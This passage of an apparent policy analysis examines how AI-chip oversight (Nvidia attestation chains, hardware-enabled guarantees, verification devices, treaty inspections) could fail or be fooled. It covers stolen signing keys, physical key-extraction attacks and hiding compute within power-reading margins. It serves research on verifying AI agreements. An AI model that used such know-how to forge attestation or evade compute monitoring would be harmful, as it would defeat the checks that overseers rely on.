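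A government's control over AI chips depends more on where the suppliers are than on how many there are. Splitting Nvidia into four American companies would leave the United States with nearly the same power to exclude buyers, because all four would need the same licences and probably the same factory. One strong competitor in China, with its own factories, would weaken that power even if Nvidia kept every customer elsewhere. A treaty would need both the American and Chinese governments to accept meters or inspections on their own companies' chips, and Nvidia's market share outside China would not help to persuade Beijing.

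## Can the means of oversight become the single point of compromise?

Inspectors cannot watch every server, so many plans for overseeing AI chips rely on the chips to report on themselves. Location verification works only if the chip's signing key stays secret. A recomputation check is more convincing when the chip, rather than the company under audit, records which software ran. Attestation produces these signed reports. Every Nvidia chip that offers it depends on the same Nvidia keys and services, so an attacker who captured one of those keys or services might be able to mislead every auditor at once.

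### How a chip proves what it is running

Nvidia added attestation to its AI chips as part of confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a server without trusting its owner. The main processor encrypts the customer's share of memory, and data travel to the GPU encrypted. The GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia's version requires a suitable Intel or AMD processor, which produces its own attestation.

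Nvidia documents the process only in outline, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs it for the H100. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own secret key fused into its circuits, where only a small security processor can read it. When the chip starts, permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, and that firmware checks the next. The chip mixes its secret key with hashes of the firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 hashes of its firmware and settings.

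The customer runs a program called the verifier, which checks whether the signature came from a real Nvidia chip. It follows a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement that a key is genuine. The chip's secret key signs the certificate for the attestation key, Nvidia signs the one for the chip's key, and the chain ends at a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with one Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and downloads the expected hashes of approved firmware from another. If a hash does not match, the verifier rejects the chip.

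The table gives the worst case at each link if every AI chip depended on this chain.

| Link | What an attacker could do | Who would be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's secret key, stolen | pose as that chip from another computer | anyone who trusts that chip |
| Chip design, with a flaw that reveals secret keys | pose as any chip of that design within reach | anyone who trusts that generation |
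| Nvidia's firmware-signing key, stolen | write firmware that chips accept as genuine | every owner of a chip that accepts the key |
| Nvidia's certificate keys, stolen | certify fake chips as real | every customer and auditor |
| Nvidia's online services, captured or shut down | approve bad firmware, or stop all checks | everyone who relies on the services |
| Verifier program, with a flaw | get a false report accepted | everyone who runs the same program |

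Some links protect against the failure of others. A thief with the firmware key could sign a malicious program, but the hash in the chip's report would not match Nvidia's list unless the program also falsified the report. The certificate keys have no such backup. Whoever held them could make an ordinary computer pass for any number of Nvidia chips until Nvidia noticed and replaced the certificates.

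Nvidia can deal with one stolen chip key by revoking one certificate. If attackers could extract keys from a whole generation of chips, revoking all the certificates would leave customers who require attestation unable to use any chip of that generation. The Blackwell generation made up more than a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) shows how attestation concentrates trust. It describes a system that lets customers rent GPUs from strangers without trusting the data centre owner, operating system or network. They must still trust Intel and Nvidia to have built their protections correctly, an Intel service to check the processor's report, and standard cryptography. The system protects customers from hundreds of possible cheats, but they have no defence if one of the few remaining trusted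 parties fails.

An auditor who accepted reports from several makers' chains would give a forger more chains to attack, just as a second stack gives a thief a second place to steal a model. But breaking one chain would let the forger fake reports for fewer chips. An auditor who knew from sales records which chips a company owned could also reject reports from any other make of chip.

### How well have chip security features held up?

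Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked whether rival states could rely on features like these to check a treaty. They cite a count by Intel of 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the component on which a chip's other security checks depend.)

The figure shows that such flaws are common, but not how many remain or how serious they are. A shorter list of known flaws in Nvidia's chips would be weak evidence that they were safer, because Nvidia's technology is newer and mostly closed, and the company said at the time that it had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

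Certification has not been a reliable guide either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high security rating. Apple's record is more encouraging. People used to bypass the iPhone's start-up checks routinely, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips will soon improve as much, because companies are reluctant to give up speed or delay a release for security. Mistakes are also expensive to fix, since no update can correct a flawed circuit. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

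### What researchers have found in Nvidia's chain

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is one of the few outside examinations of Nvidia's confidential computing. The researchers tested how much of an H100 the server's owner could still see with the protection on. Almost all of the chip's control registers, the small storage locations through which software manages it, no longer returned data. But 1,042 locations still did, and Nvidia has not published what most of them do.

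Some information about the commands sent between the processor and GPU also travelled unencrypted. A hostile owner could use it to follow the work and perhaps interfere with the order of commands. The researchers could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because the code is closed. None of this amounts to forging an attestation report. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia.

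Attestation also does not cover some of the equipment that large models need. Blackwell GPUs exchange data through shared switches. A customer can confirm that the GPUs are genuine and the links are working, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the customer cannot yet get signed evidence of which program manages the switches or how it has configured them to route data.

More serious failures have come from the processors that Nvidia's protection relies on. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protections. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could also use some of those keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI work without the protection that attestation is meant to confirm.

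Intel (2025) replied that it had already said its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" such protections exist to handle. Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who rents from a careful cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders, but it is no use to a treaty inspector, because the party under inspection owns the building and can open the servers.

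The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, from September 2026, that also required physical access and defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections. Buying processors from both companies would not have helped against either attack. By contrast, operating systems from unrelated families shared very few flaws in the study by Garcia and colleagues.

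The final link, between the chip's report and the person relying on it, is also vulnerable. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied a common method of combining attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one, because the evidence identifies the server's software but not the machine that is answering. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the weakness affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems, much as the TCP flaws affected unrelated operating systems.

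### The dispute over the H20

Governments also worry that a chip's maker might misuse its own position. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had found that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips was mature. The regulator also mentioned the American proposals for compulsory tracking. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that it asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting evidence.

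Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In the company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., also rejected kill switches in principle, including any that American policymakers might require. He called them single points of failure that would be a gift to hackers. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported the post on 6 August.

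Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but included a backdoor for the government, and researchers soon found flaws that others could exploit. He accepted features such as remote wiping on a phone because they are optional software that the user controls.

Outsiders could check little of what either side claimed. The regulator relied on unnamed experts, and Nvidia's denial concerned chips whose firmware is largely closed. An independent laboratory might find a backdoor but would struggle to prove that none exists.

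Nvidia's later conduct has blurred Reber's distinction. In November 2026 it made its location software, previously optional, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The software can report on a chip without disabling it. Nvidia can also revoke a chip's certificate, in which case the chip would keep running but customers who require attestation would refuse to use it. This is far weaker than a kill switch, but it lets one company decide which chips others will trust.

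### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Attestation also assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Rival chip makers may use the same published algorithms, so a weakness in one algorithm could affect chips that share no circuits or code.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the flaws are mathematical, correcting a programming error would not remove them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency, NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than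 planned.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Readers of the statement therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or something else, whether any AI chip uses an affected algorithm, or how much computing power an attack would need. The statement is not evidence that anyone can forge a chip's attestation, but it does not rule it out.

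If a signature algorithm that chips rely on were to fail, the damage would depend on where each chip stores the code that checks signatures. Vendors could update verifiers and most firmware but not permanent start-up code, so some chips might never again be able to prove that they had started with genuine firmware.

Cryptographers deliberately accept this kind of monoculture. As Anthropic and OpenAI put it, systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and specialists can test one public standard far more thoroughly than fifty private ones. But when a standard fails, it fails for everyone who uses it. Chip designers could reduce that risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

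### Dividing control among several parties

Some researchers want to make oversight less dependent on the chip vendor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their memory timing, without a vendor key. That could help show which chip is responding and where it is, but an auditor would still need another way to learn what firmware it runs.

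*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system that would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guard processor. The guard processor would monitor all data going in and out and could sign statements about the accelerator's work. The design would be open source so that any government could search it for backdoors. If someone tried to open the enclosure, separate circuits would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. Nobody could trigger those circuits remotely.

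The power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between. The companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposes that the guard processor accept an update only after enough of the parties chosen in advance approve it.

The number of approvals matters a great deal. Suppose there are five parties. In a given year, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing each party's key, and each party has a 5 percent chance of refusing to sign a necessary update. If three approvals are enough, an attacker needs at least three keys, and the chance of getting them is

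10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

Three refusals would also be needed to block an update, so the chance of that is the same.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker can approve a false update | Chance that a necessary update is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds the only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

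These figures assume that the parties act and fail independently. Allied states might refuse together, and if all five kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key.

Besides leaving a flaw unrepaired, a blocked update could shut chips down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guard processor might stop a chip that has missed a regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months. If updates needed all five approvals, each state would hold the kind of kill switch that Reber objected to, because it could shut down every chip in the system by withholding its signature.

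Dividing the keys also does not protect against a flaw in the guard processor's shared design, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes making compatible with several types of accelerator.

The quickest version would change the firmware on existing chips. But those chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's key would remain a single point of compromise. Building the guard processor into new accelerators would take longer. The study estimates that the new chips would displace the old ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034.

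### Checking chips with separate hardware

Baker and colleagues propose moving the checks off the AI chip and onto separate devices. Unlike an accelerator, a checking device can be slow and simple. States could add these devices to chips already in use, and could replace a faulty one without replacing the accelerator.

One type of device would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Another would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would compare these records with what the company had declared, and rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides guarded. If the company had hidden a large job, its chips would use more power than the declared work needed, or the declared work would seem to run too slowly.

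Outside devices give less precise evidence than a trustworthy chip could. To record all the traffic between accelerators, makers would have to redesign networking hardware that is sometimes in the same package as the chip. A company could hide a small job within the margin of error of power readings. Precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every accelerator. Baker and colleagues also concede that dedicated security devices have a poor record, though they expect a simple device to be easier to secure than an AI chip.

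They recommend that all parties use the same device, with a simple, public design, so each side can check that the other has not hidden a spying function in it. Each side would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. This is a monoculture too, and a flaw in the design could blind inspectors in every country at once. But if the devices only listened and had no connection to the outside, the flaw would be much less likely to let anyone stop the accelerators or steal the models running on them.

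Baker and colleagues would therefore add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies, none of which relies on special hardware. These checks would provide dissimilar redundancy, since a stolen signing key does not make an engineer any less likely to report a secret training run. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

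## Can a shared platform be made to fail less uniformly?

Replacing half the world's Nvidia chips with another maker's would take years. An easier approach is to keep the common platform but make the systems that use it less likely to fail together, for instance by randomizing the layout of each copy of a program, installing updates at different times or using a second program to check the first. Some of these measures make monitoring harder.

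### Shuffling the copies

In a typical memory attack, an intruder sends a program more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites the memory address of the program's next instruction with the address of code that will do something harmful. If every copy of the program is laid out in memory the same way, an address that works on the intruder's test machine works on all the others.

Address space layout randomisation removes that certainty. The operating system loads the parts of a program at random positions, so the intruder has to guess. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add this kind of diversity to Windows Vista. eWeek reported that Geer spoke of "total vindication" but insisted that the risks of Microsoft's near-monopoly had not changed.

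Windows Vista randomly placed a program's code at one of 256 positions. An intruder who made one guess on each of 10,000 servers would get into about 39 of them instead of all 10,000, and most of the wrong guesses would crash the program. This helps a lot if each server holds different customers' records, but hardly at all if every server holds the same AI model, because a thief needs only one copy. Current 64-bit systems have room for far more positions. With 2²⁸ (about 268 million), the chance that even one of the 10,000 guesses succeeds would be roughly one in 27,000.

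*ΔBreakpad* (2017) describes this coarse form of randomisation as widely used and a significant obstacle to memory attacks. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers systems that go further and also alter a program's instructions at random, so that code an intruder injects won't run properly. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes compilers that give the same code different memory layouts. The compiler in *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* (2020) produces many versions of a program from one source and lets the user choose how much speed to give up for more variety.

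However, an intruder who can read a program's memory doesn't need to guess how its code was shuffled. In a "just-in-time" attack, the intruder reads the code first and then builds the attack to fit it. One defense is to reshuffle the code while the program runs, and *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2019) examines how quickly this would have to happen.

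Randomisation also does nothing about mistakes in a program's logic, because every variant comes from the same source code. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the variants would all count as one program. The servers with the ShadowMQ weakness ran code hidden in messages because their message-unpacking tool works that way, and they would have done so in any memory layout. The Container Toolkit flaw let a customer's container influence a privileged program through its settings, which also requires no memory address. Randomisation would not have corrected Claude's wrong tokens, and it does not protect against a stolen signing key.

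In the AI stack, randomisation is most useful against memory errors in drivers and serving software. Linux can already load the kernel part of Nvidia's driver at a random address. Only Nvidia can produce differently compiled versions of the parts it keeps closed.

### What shuffling does to monitoring

Identical software makes it easier to report bugs and to confirm that a program is genuine, as *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* acknowledges. For example, attestation relies on a short list of approved firmware hashes. If Nvidia compiled a different version for each of a million chips, the list would need a million entries, and a malicious version would be easier to hide among them.

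Randomising the layout when the program loads avoids this problem, because the stored file is the same on every machine and the system can check its hash before shuffling. The shuffling also does not change the arithmetic, so it should not affect an auditor's recomputation check.

Compiling different variants of a program also makes crash reports harder to group. Vendors normally group them by where in the program each crash occurred, and that location differs between variants. *ΔBreakpad* adapts a crash-reporting system to handle this. Until vendors routinely use such tools, they could mistake one bug that affects many customers for many unrelated bugs.

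But variety can also protect a patch. *ΔBreakpad* notes that it can hinder attackers who compare the old and new versions. If the compiler rearranges the whole program for each release, the few changes that matter are hidden among thousands of irrelevant ones. This could give operators more time to install the patch, though nobody seems to have measured how much now that attackers use AI agents to compare versions.

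### Releasing updates in stages

A staged update goes to a small share of machines first, and the vendor extends it only if those machines keep working. Staging briefly makes the population less uniform, at the time when a new release is most likely to cause trouble.

Suppose a vendor supplies a driver to a million machines, and a faulty release crashes each one that installs it. The vendor takes 78 minutes to notice and withdraw it, as CrowdStrike did. If the machines install the release at a steady rate over two hours, the number that crash is

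1,000,000 × 78 ÷ 120 = 650,000

Now suppose the vendor plans to send the release to 1 percent of machines, then 10 percent, 50 percent and finally all of them, with a day between stages. The release crashes 10,000 machines in the first stage, and the vendor withdraws it before the second.

Waiting has a cost when the release repairs a security flaw. During the three intervals between stages, 99, 90 and 50 percent of machines lack the patch, so the average machine waits

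0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 intervals

The vendor can shorten the intervals, but then it will miss faults that take longer to appear. The table compares a fault that the vendor catches after 78 minutes with one that takes 12 hours to appear.

| Release schedule | Machines hit, fault caught in 78 minutes | Machines hit, fault caught in 12 hours | Average wait for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, over two hours | 650,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 hour |
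| Four stages, two hours apart | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.8 hours |
| Four stages, a day apart | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.4 days |

Two-hour stages are a good compromise for an urgent patch, since they catch the worst crashes and delay the repair by only a few hours. Day-long stages suit an ordinary release but are too slow for an urgent patch, because an attacker who worked out the flaw from the patch within a day could still attack nine-tenths of the machines.

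Pressure to patch quickly is growing. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of greater operational risk for organisations that cannot keep up with faster patching. Operators can sometimes avoid choosing between patching quickly and testing first by switching off the vulnerable feature while they test the patch, as they could with Nvidia's Container Toolkit.

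The first stage must also be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a fraction q of machines, the chance of seeing it in a first stage of m machines is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With 10,000 machines, a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 is almost certain to appear, but one that affects one in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. If the fault affects only a type of chip that the first stage leaves out, the chance is zero. Some faults also appear only under certain conditions. Prysm's faulty code ran on test networks for a month before the Ethereum incident, and a date that the software cannot handle would affect every stage at once.

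Staging an update helps monitoring by letting an operator compare the crash rates or answer quality of two versions while they run side by side. A difference suggests that the new release is the cause. An operator that updates everything at once can only compare this week with last week, when users may have been asking different questions. Staging also requires more record-keeping, because an auditor who wants to rerun a piece of work must know which version each server was running at the time.

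### A second compiler as a witness

Shuffling and staging protect a system from attackers and accidents. Diversity can also provide evidence about whether a program is what its maker claims.

Reading a program's source code may not reveal everything the program does, because the machine runs the output of a compiler, and a tampered compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in a 1974 security evaluation of an operating system called Multics, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson made it famous in a 1984 lecture. A tampered compiler could recognise the login program and insert a back door, and it could recognise its own source code and insert the tampering again. Recompiling the compiler from clean source would not remove the tampering, because the only available compiler would put it back.

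Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, the maker has used the suspect compiler to compile its own source code. The test needs a second, unrelated compiler for the same language:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new working compiler.
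2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from step 1 will look very different from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if the suspect contains no hidden instructions, both implement the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler compares this to two versions of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Their machine code differs, but both print 4. If the suspect does contain hidden instructions, the second compiler should not add them, and the comparison in step 3 fails.

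Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the compiler corresponds to its source code. He also ran the test on four compilers: a small C compiler, two Lisp compilers (one of them deliberately tampered with) and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

Wheeler argues that the method survives Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs often make the same mistakes, because it looks for deliberate tampering. Two compilers might share an innocent bug, but they are extremely unlikely to contain the same elaborate hidden code by accident, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

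Unlike a second AI stack, the second compiler does not give thieves another way in. It can be slow, it doesn't have to serve customers, and its owner can keep it secret. If an attacker corrupts only the second compiler, the likely result is a false alarm.

The test has practical limits. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, so someone must still read the source for malicious instructions. The compiler must give the same output every time it runs on the same input. Wheeler found that many organisations could not rebuild their own software exactly, because they had not recorded everything that went into it. Auditors of AI work face the same obstacle when a provider fails to record its library versions and batch sizes.

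Outsiders could not run this test on the closed tool that produces the final machine code for Nvidia's GPUs, because they lack its source. It would be more useful for open designs, such as the guard processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for monitoring accelerators. Publishing the processor's source code would reassure a rival government only if the chips ran a program built from that source. Each government could compile the code itself, after using its own compiler to check the one the designers used. A similar check would help with any separate verification devices that the parties agree to install.

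### Software that runs on several makers' chips

Cross-chip software lets developers change accelerators without rewriting their models. When a program calls PyTorch to multiply two matrices, PyTorch looks up a routine for the chip in use. On an Nvidia GPU the routine comes from the CUDA libraries, and on an AMD GPU from AMD's equivalent, ROCm. PyTorch has similar connections, called backends, for chips from Intel, Apple, Google and Huawei.

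OpenXLA, an open-source project backed by Google and other large technology companies, works at the next layer down. Its compiler, XLA, accepts models from PyTorch, JAX and other frameworks in a common format and translates them into code for the chosen chip.

A company that uses these tools on AMD's chips doesn't need CUDA or Nvidia's driver, so a flaw in either would not affect it. But it still depends on PyTorch, as do competitors that use Nvidia chips. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious model file could run its own code on a user's machine, even with the loading option meant to prevent this. PyTorch loads such files the same way on any accelerator.

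A made-up example shows how much the dependency shrinks. Suppose a chip's own software has a 4 percent chance each year of a flaw that stops everything on that chip, and the framework has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that stops everything on every chip. A company that uses only Nvidia chips faces a complete stop with probability

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 percent

If the company can run its models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and either set can carry the full load, it stops completely only when the framework fails or both chips' software fails:

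0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percent

Most of the remaining risk is in the framework. But if the same flaws let an intruder copy the model, the chance of theft through at least one of them rises from 5.0 to 8.8 percent.

Cross-chip software therefore moves the shared dependency up a layer and makes it smaller if the framework is more reliable than the chip software. The dependency also moves to code that outsiders can read and compile, so different users could build shuffled versions of it or check its compiler by Wheeler's method. However, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) points out that a bank or hospital using free software has little recourse when that software has a serious bug.

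A common compiler still contains separate parts for each chip. For example, the compiler bug that spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025 was confined to XLA's code for TPUs. XLA's output for Nvidia GPUs still relies on Nvidia's libraries and driver, so running OpenXLA on an all-Nvidia fleet adds a shared component without removing any.

For monitoring, a common framework offers one place to record what a model did on any chip. Those records are only as reliable as the operator who keeps them, and the same computation will still give slightly different results on different chips. Portable software also makes it easier to move a model to Huawei's chips, which weakens control through a dominant supplier.

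### How finance regulators treat shared suppliers

Banks depend on a few technology companies for much more than AI. So far, regulators have preferred to supervise the largest suppliers and make each bank plan for losing one, rather than impose the kind of market-share cap that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority, one of the three. They considered both how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it, according to PayTechLaw's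 *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, which are now under direct European oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The 19 include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.

Nvidia is not on that list. Some banks buy chips directly, but the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies, notes that many more depend on chip suppliers indirectly, through cloud companies. In its October 2025 study, the Board called specialised chips the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. It thought more chip suppliers would reduce a critical dependency, but saw only modest signs of growing competition. It also warned that a bank with too many suppliers might struggle to manage the complexity, which was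 Aucsmith's argument for standardising.

Regulators know little about how exposed banks are. The Board's survey of its members drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and found little evidence that any of them had studied in depth whether banks could replace their AI services. British data are among the best available. In 2024 the three most common cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of the cloud services that UK financial firms reported using for AI, which implies an effective number of cloud providers of about five at most. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of those that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022.

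In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Under the last, which covers outside suppliers, a firm should record its exposure to AI providers and their supply chains. It should also have an exit plan for its most important uses, which might rely on another provider or on staff doing the work by hand. The draft also suggests that firms run joint exercises with suppliers and ask an AI provider how it has tested its ability to cope with a severe hardware shortage. The Board issued the final version in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*. The practices are not legally binding, and firms can choose which ones to adopt.

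The Board's concern grew over the summer. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, stressed the resilience of critical technology providers in a letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Martin reports that he asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), he also wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. That ability would shorten a shared failure even if nothing could prevent it.

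Firms that rely on the same AI technology can face common risks even if they use it differently, according to European Central Bank research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Differences in use can keep a rare bug from crashing every firm at once, as with Tandem's computers, but they do not help when a supplier fails. A Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments at the financial company Revolut and affected several other institutions, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*.

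An exit plan can overlook a fault that would disable both the original service and its backup. Suppose a bank runs its fraud detection on Amazon's cloud and names Microsoft's as the alternative. The plan works if Amazon's data centre loses power, but it may not if both clouds run the service on Nvidia chips and receive the same faulty driver release in the same week. A regulator could spot such plans if firms' registers also recorded the accelerator, driver version and framework behind each important AI service. Staff who can do the work by hand are a more independent backup, though few banks employ enough of them to check every card payment.
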